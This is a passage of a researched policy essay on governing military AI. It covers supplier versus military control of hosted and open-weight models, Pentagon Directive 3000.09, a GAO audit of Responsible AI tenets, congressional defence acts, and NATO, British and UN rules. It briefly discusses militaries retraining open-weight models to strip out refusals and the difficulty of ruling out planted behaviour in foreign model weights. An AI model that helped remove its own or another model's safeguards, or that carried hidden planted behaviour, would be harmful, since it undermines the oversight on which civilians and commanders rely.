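Nguyen's answer, a statute, seems the best of these. It would apply to every supplier, and neither a company nor the Pentagon could change it alone. But it would take time, and Congress may never agree on one. Until it does, an "any lawful use" clause leaves the Pentagon's lawyers to interpret most of the limits, including a directive on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon can rewrite.

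It would also help to separate refusing to supply a model from disabling one that is in use. A company that objects to an operation could decline to renew its contract or provide the next version, with, say, six months' notice, but it would have no power to interrupt the version already in the field. The military would have time to find a replacement, and the company wouldn't have to keep working indefinitely on uses it opposes.

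### Hosted models and models a force runs itself

How much power a supplier has also depends on where the model runs. With a hosted model, the supplier keeps the weights on computers it controls, and the military sends requests to those computers. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and train it further. A supplier can also install a model on computers that the military controls without publishing the weights. MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports that Anthropic told the appeals court it can't control how the military uses Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, so Claude seems to have been close to this last arrangement.

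| | Hosted by the supplier | Supplier's private model on military computers | Open-weight model on military computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut off access? | Supplier or military | Military; the supplier can refuse future versions | Military only |
| Who decides when it changes? | Supplier, unless the contract fixes the version | Military, but the supplier makes the updates | Military |
| Who can train it further? | Supplier, or the military within set limits | Depends on the contract | Military |
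| Does it work without an outside connection? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who watches for faults? | Both | Mostly the military | Military |
| Who repairs the model? | Supplier | Mostly the supplier | Military or an outside contractor |

NSPM-11 allows agencies to adapt both commercial and open-source technology. Open weights are attractive to a force that worries about a supplier's veto. Once the force has copied the weights, nobody else can withdraw or change that copy. Testers can examine the exact version that analysts use, and an investigator can run it again a year later to see why it recommended a target. The force can also train the model on its own doctrine or remove refusals that interfere with lawful work.

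But the force then has to do much of the supplier's job. It needs engineers who can find the cause of a fault and retrain the model without creating new faults. It also needs its own monitoring. If that took the same share of computing power as OpenAI's, a force using 1,000 chips to run its models would need about 200 more. A supplier that hosts the model can notice a fault in one customer's work and correct it for everyone, while a force that keeps its records secret may have to discover the same fault by itself.

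Recalling a faulty version can also be harder with an open-weight model. The supplier of a hosted model can replace it in one place. Owning an open-weight model gives a military the right to stop its use everywhere, but if 40 headquarters each hold a copy, somebody has to make sure that all 40 have stopped using it, including any that are out of contact.

Using an open-weight model also means giving up some capability. The best hosted models are some months ahead of the best open-weight ones, most of which come from Chinese companies. An American force would have good reason to avoid the Chinese models, because it can't inspect billions of weights well enough to rule out planted behaviour. A model that is some months behind may be adequate for summarising reports but inadequate for defending a network against an enemy with the latest models.

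A military can also reduce its dependence by using several suppliers. Michael, the under secretary, told CNBC that relying on any one partner is "irresponsible". If the first supplier withdraws, a second protects the force only if staff have already tested its model on the same tasks. Two models can respond quite differently to the same instructions, and they may also make the same mistakes. The switch would also come at a bad time, during a dispute or a war.

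A force can make different choices for different tasks. It could use the newest hosted model for office work, where losing access for a week is a nuisance. For targeting support, it could keep a tested version on its own computers and replace it only after a newer one has passed the same tests, group by group. That older version would be the fallback if a supplier left or an update went wrong. The force would have to maintain it, have staff practise with it, and accept that the model used for its most consequential work would sometimes not be the newest.

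## Which rules bind armed forces, and do they follow them?

The rules that bind armed forces differ in how easily they can be dropped. A treaty binds a state until the state withdraws, and a statute binds a ministry until the legislature changes it. An internal directive binds officials only until their superiors rewrite or waive it. A force that keeps an older, tested model for targeting under its own policy can drop that policy at short notice. Principles set aims, usually without a procedure for meeting them, and political declarations are promises between governments that no court can enforce.

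| Kind of rule | Examples | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Additional Protocol I | The state's own lawyers and courts, sometimes international courts or UN inquiries | Prosecution or compensation |
| Statute | The yearly American defence authorization acts | Committees of Congress and their auditors | Hearings, sometimes cuts in funding |
| Internal directive | Directive 3000.09 (US), JSP 936 (UK) | Officials of the same ministry | Refusal of approval, or discipline |
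| Principle | The American principles of 2020 and NATO's of 2021 | Mostly the organisation that builds or buys the system | Nothing automatic |
| Political declaration | The 2023 declaration on military AI | Nobody | Criticism from other governments |

### Who enforces the law of war?

Britain, China and Russia are parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel are not, though they accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Article 36 of the protocol requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States carries out similar reviews under its own policy.

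Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers asked about bias. Lawyers also disagree about whether decision-support software is a "means or method of warfare". A ranking tool can determine whom a force attacks, which seems a good enough reason to review it, even though the tool injures nobody by itself.

A state that carries out an unlawful attack owes reparation, and the people responsible may be tried for war crimes. In practice, mistakes rarely lead to a trial. After the 2015 strike on the Afghan hospital, the American military disciplined about 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. It punished nobody for the 2021 strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. The International Criminal Court could not normally try anyone for the attack on the school in Minab,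 because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Britain is a member, so the court could try British personnel if British authorities failed to investigate genuinely.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The most detailed American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and last rewritten in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), interprets this to mean that people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. On this reading, a commander could study an area, release a drone and leave it to pick its own target.

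The directive doesn't ban lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that American leaders may feel compelled to develop them if competitors do. The directive does require two rounds of approval by senior officials. Before formal development of a weapon starts, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must all approve it. Before the weapon goes into use, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the process for an "urgent military need".

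Many weapons are exempt from this review. A ship's supervised defences against incoming missiles don't need it, and neither do "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. Decision-support software isn't a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it.

Under these rules, a drone that chooses one tank by itself may need two rounds of approval from senior Pentagon officials, while software that puts 1,000 people on a target list needs neither, provided a person approves each name and the missile goes where that person sends it. If each approval takes 20 seconds, the drone may well have had more scrutiny than the list.

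CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. According to its subtitle, software, not drones, will decide the next war. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers updating the definitions to rewriting them completely, and complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

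The main advantage of the wider definition is that it would bring Maven under review, but it would also give three very senior officials much more to review. Maven combines many tools, and the Pentagon wants to replace the models inside such systems within 30 days of each new release. Reviewing every version would either delay the updates or become a formality. The officials would probably do better to approve a function, such as nominating people as targets, along with limits on its error rates and the tests each new version must pass. They would then need to conduct another review only if the function or the limits changed.

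NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 version remained in force. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, explaining what it changed and why.

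The Pentagon must also report to Congress each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Since the act for 2026, it must notify the committees of any waiver of the directive within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. These requirements make it harder to bypass the directive quietly, but they don't let Congress stop a waiver, and Congress learns nothing from them about targeting tools that never needed a waiver.

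### Speed as policy

In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the officials who apply these rules to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". They must also approach risk trade-offs and other "subjective questions as if we were at war".

The argument has some force. If an enemy's software finds American launchers faster than American software finds the enemy's, soldiers will die, and auditors will not attribute their deaths to caution. But the strategy compares the two risks without estimating either, and gives the same answer for every task, from drafting supply orders to nominating targets.

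The strategy also rewards projects for deploying quickly, being widely used and having an impact on missions. Hegseth ordered measures of all three. Officials rank projects by speed and impact, and future funding is to depend mainly on usage and impact. Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a budget review. The strategy doesn't call for anyone to report an error rate, so a project manager who spends three months measuring one can expect to fall in the ranking. A commander could still argue that wrongly approved targets count against a tool's mission impact.

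The Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. That presumably covers most of the rules in the table's third and fourth rows, including the Pentagon's testing manuals and its questionnaires on bias. It is less clear whether the board could waive Directive 3000.09, which reserves that power for the deputy secretary. The board can't waive treaties the United States is party to or reporting duties that Congress has written into law.

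Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, now holds several of these powers. He sets up the waiver board and is one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. Since August 2025, his office has also supervised CDAO, which runs the Responsible AI programme. CDAO previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, so it could take a disagreement to someone who wasn't also responsible for removing barriers.

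### Do the 2020 principles still stand?

The principles do not seem to have been repealed. In October 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, still described the Pentagon's approach to AI as putting them into practice. CDAO describes them on its website as the first such principles that any military adopted. They also have some basis in law, since the act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to include "compliance with ethical principles" in a common method for assessing its AI models.

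Hegseth has nevertheless changed how officials are likely to interpret the principles. In a speech at SpaceX in January, he dismissed "equitable AI", and "equitable" is the official name of the principle on bias. The strategy doesn't use that phrase, but its passage on "Responsible AI", under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", says that diversity, equity, inclusion and "social ideology" have no place in the department. It then orders CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy.

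None of this literally forbids an analyst from comparing false positive rates between two ethnic groups. A tool that wrongly flags 23% of one group's civilians is inaccurate, and the strategy calls for accurate tools. But an engineer who asks for funding to measure errors by ethnicity now has to explain to a superior why this isn't the kind of work the secretary has condemned, and some may decide not to ask. CDAO could remove the doubt by stating explicitly that group error rates count as accuracy.

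Even before 2026, the principles had little force of their own. A May 2021 memorandum set out six "tenets" for carrying them out, on matters such as governance, trust and checking requirements. An official who ignores the tenets breaks no rule that carries a penalty. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's audit, told NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets were important but were "not a department instruction".

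### What the auditors found in ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is the best available evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its guidelines. A Senate committee asked for the review in 2024. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, each about one AI project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), these were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction. The projects included software that recognises targets automatically and agents that carry out tasks on their own.

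EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives most of the survey's results.

| Answer about the chosen project | Components out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step on governance | 10 |
| Had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 |
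| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Said that no requirements matched the tenets | 4 |

The components did better on questions about committees than on questions about the systems themselves. Nearly every component could point to an oversight body, but four projects had no requirements that matched the tenets, so their developers could deliver what the Pentagon had ordered without addressing the tenets at all. Three components didn't know whether their systems would be monitored, while the rest expected monitoring. The governability principle requires that people be able to detect unintended consequences, and it is hard to see how they could if nobody monitors the outputs.

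Some of these answers look worse than they are. Czyz told NPR that several projects were at an early stage, when developers may not have written the requirements yet. The answer about risks is also ambiguous. Six components had found risks, which may only mean they had looked for them. The other four may have safer projects or may not have looked.

Ten projects can't represent the whole department, as GAO warned. CDAO officials counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher, so the survey covered less than 3% of them. Even if the auditors had drawn the ten at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share from 12% to 74%. The components also described their own projects, and they answered between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, although GAO updated its descriptions of the projects until March 2026. The survey therefore can't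 show whether the new emphasis on speed has changed anyone's behaviour. The presence or absence of a matching requirement also doesn't prove whether a system is seriously biased.

The findings on staff and unfinished work don't depend on a sample. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten Responsible AI posts at CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 three were filled, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganisation. If the three people divided the 378 known projects equally, each would have 126, with about two working days a year for each project. In practice the components do most of the work themselves, but several told the auditors that they needed more access to Responsible AI expertise.

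The Pentagon's 2022 plan for carrying out the tenets contains 64 tasks. In April 2026, CDAO's records listed 29 as incomplete. The council that should coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because its members had other priorities, among them a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said they had run into problems in those months that the council could have helped with. The council has met since, but still has no charter that states its purpose or how often it should meet.

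Bot Mutiny reports two smaller findings that matter more for targeting than the missing charter. A Marine Corps official said the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, where most targeting work probably takes place. An Air Force official said suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. Either problem would make it hard for a team to follow the guidelines, even if it wanted to.

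GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations in an email. By 22 October, after only eight days, it had carried out neither, and it didn't tell NPR when it would. GAO can't force it to act. GAO also suggested that Congress order the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on AI staff and cooperation, which were still open in May 2026.

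Meanwhile the organisation keeps changing. The trade site Soldier Systems (2026) carried the announcement of a "Super Intelligence Office", which supports Maven and is meant to enable an "SI-First" military. Each new office or name makes it a little harder to tell who is accountable to Congress for the remaining 29 tasks.

### What Congress has written into law

A statute can bind the armed forces more firmly than the principles, because neither Hegseth nor the waiver board can set it aside. Congress usually puts such rules in the National Defense Authorization Act because it passes one every year.

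The act for 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. One requires a team led by CDAO to create the common assessment method that mentions ethical principles. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no minimum standard of performance and left important terms undefined. The team has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028 to assess the department's major systems. If the Pentagon replaces its models as quickly as it wants to, it will have replaced many of them several times by then.

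The provision also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department. Maven easily qualifies, but a specialised tool that 40 analysts use to rank suspected fighters doesn't unless officials count it as part of a larger system. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and a threshold based on possible harm would have suited targeting better.

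The same act requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to prepare a policy for very advanced AI, including safeguards for human decision-making. The committee has no budget or staff of its own and must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. At the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline or that it had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either step, so it may have met the deadline, but the deadline puts little pressure on officials if outsiders can't tell whether they met it.

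The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft for 2027, finished on 10 June 2026. The draft would put the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, together with the directive's review process. According to the Arms Control Association, it would add to that standard the requirements that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation, and that a fail-safe allow manual control. Operators would have to receive enough data to monitor the system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

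The record-keeping rule could be the most useful of these for decision support. Investigators of a strike like the one in Minab could use the record to see which entry put the building on the list and how old that entry was. The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it might apply to software that the directive leaves out. The committee also wanted a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Aviation authorities have long learned from near misses in this way. Such reports are especially valuable in targeting, because a mistake that an analyst caught is much easier to study than one that killed the witnesses.

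The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its draft would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The text follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The draft would forbid leaving the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon to AI or an autonomous system. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate Democratic bill would have banned. It was also less specific about domestic surveillance than other proposals were. "Appropriate" remains undefined, but an inspector can check for the items on the list.

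Supporters of such rules, including the Center for American Progress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, wanted robust safeguards in the final act. The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December the two leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on.

It is not yet clear how much of the Senate's framework survived in the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its parts on procurement and on research and testing list no section about human judgment over weapons or a repository for AI incidents. This is only weak evidence that the negotiators dropped them, because Congress put the corresponding provisions for 2026 in later parts of that act.

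| Matter | Senate committee, June 2026 | Final text, procurement and research titles |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over force | Standard and review process written into law | No section listed |
| Incidents and near misses | Central store of reports | No section listed |
| Independent testing | Realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" | Sections on the testing office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports and an alternative testing route |
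| Security of AI data | Not among the main AI provisions | A pilot programme on automated tools |
| Autonomous vessels | Not among the main AI provisions | Autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels |

The testing office had removed its public reports from its website. If the section on annual reports restores access, outsiders will again be able to compare a supplier's claims with an official test.

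*Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (The Defense Post, 2026) reports that the US defence bill authorises $1.141 trillion but sets no limits on the war with Iran. Congress chose to demand information instead. *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) describes the bill as an attempt to restrain Hegseth through oversight of that war and of operations against drug cartels. The bill was still a draft on 9 December, and both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it.

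If the Pentagon breaks such a law, Congress can hold hearings, withhold money or delay the confirmation of officials. Courts seldom intervene, because it is hard for anyone to show that a missing report on a targeting system has harmed them personally. Enforcement therefore depends on whether a few committee members stay interested.

### NATO and Britain

NATO has much less power over its members than Congress has over the Pentagon. Its principles apply to the alliance's own systems and serve as guidance for members' forces, but NATO can't inspect a national targeting tool or punish a government for using a biased one. In October 2022, defence ministers set up a NATO review board for data and AI, with a representative from each member. The board's certification standard, due by the end of 2023, would have given buyers a common test. In 2026, NATO still lacked an overarching standard for monitoring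 bias mitigation.

In March 2025, NATO acquired its own version of Maven from Palantir for its operational headquarters, about six months after setting out its requirements. It did so without an alliance-wide standard for testing the system. NATO's agencies have an internal framework that ties the required checks to a project's risk, so the system may still have been tested. But member governments have no agreed pass mark for judging the results.

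Britain relies on an internal Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936. Its first part, published in November 2024, is mandatory for defence staff. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers all kinds of AI, from decision-support tools to armed drones. Riskier systems receive more scrutiny. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer serious ones to more senior staff.

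This covers what the American rules leave out, but the officials who check compliance still work for the organisation that wants the system. Britain also has a panel of outside experts on AI ethics, which can advise but can't block a project. Parliament can question ministers afterwards. The ministry doesn't seem to have published a list of systems it refused or changed because of JSP 936, so the public can't tell whether the procedure ever blocks a system. A yearly count would help, even if it didn't name the systems.

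### Summits and treaty talks

Beyond national and alliance rules, governments have mostly made promises. The 2023 Political Declaration, an American initiative, repeats both principles almost word for word. States that endorse it say they should minimise unintended bias and be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It created no inspectors or reporting duty, so a government that ignores it risks only embarrassment, and only if other governments find out.

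A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where about 60 states, including China, backed a call to action. A similar number backed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The document affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourages risk assessments, testing and clear chains of command. It also calls for states to share information about their national oversight, but only where this is consistent with national security.

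So support fell as military use grew. One explanation is that each government fears accepting limits that its rivals won't. That fear is reasonable for limits on what weapons can do, but much less so for most of the A Coruña document. Testing targeting software and training officers helps a force waste fewer missiles on the wrong buildings, without making it weaker.

Only the United Nations talks are meant to produce rules that could become binding. A group of government experts on autonomous weapons meets in Geneva under a 1980 treaty on certain conventional weapons. Its task was to agree on elements of a possible new instrument and report to a conference of the treaty's members in November 2026. The draft elements would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't be used in line with humanitarian law and regulate all others. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding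 treaty by 2026, but none is in force.

The group decides by consensus, which keeps the major military powers in the talks but lets any single state block a text. Some governments and campaigners would rather move the talks to the UN General Assembly, which can vote. In November 2025, 156 states there supported a resolution on autonomous weapons and five opposed it, including the United States and Russia. A treaty without those two would still put pressure on their suppliers and on allies who fight beside them, as the ban on anti-personnel mines has done. But it wouldn't bind the two countries, which have some of the largest programmes.

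Even if the Geneva talks produce a treaty, it might not cover decision-support tools, because the talks are about weapons that select and attack targets themselves. The tools reportedly used in Gaza and Iran instead gave their output to people. A 2024 General Assembly resolution covers military AI more broadly, but it mainly invited states to submit their views.

### China and Russia

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It describes the unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human involvement throughout their use, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in their effects, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, any weapon with an off switch would be allowed. Hardly any force would want a weapon with all five, so China could support the ban and still develop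 everything it plans to use.

China's position on nuclear weapons is firmer. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Their statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command system. The Senate committee's nuclear provision would put the US part of the statement into domestic law.

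Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and opposes a new binding instrument. It accepts that people should keep control over autonomous weapons but wants each state to decide how. This is close to the American defence of "appropriate" human judgment and has the same weakness, since a state that defines its own standard is unlikely to fail it. Russia has also used the consensus rule in Geneva to resist stronger texts. The organisers of the Hague summit didn't invite Russia.

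As parties to Additional Protocol I, Russia and China must review new weapons, and their forces must take the same precautions to protect civilians as British forces. Neither country has an independent press or legislature that could expose a failure the way journalists, senators and auditors have examined Minab and the Pentagon's unfilled posts. American officials cite this as a reason not to accept international limits, and they are right that a Russian or Chinese promise would be hard to verify. But that doesn't justify leaving the Pentagon's posts empty, because the United States can check its own targeting software whatever its rivals do, and Russia's vote at the United Nations doesn't change the risk that this software will misidentify civilians.
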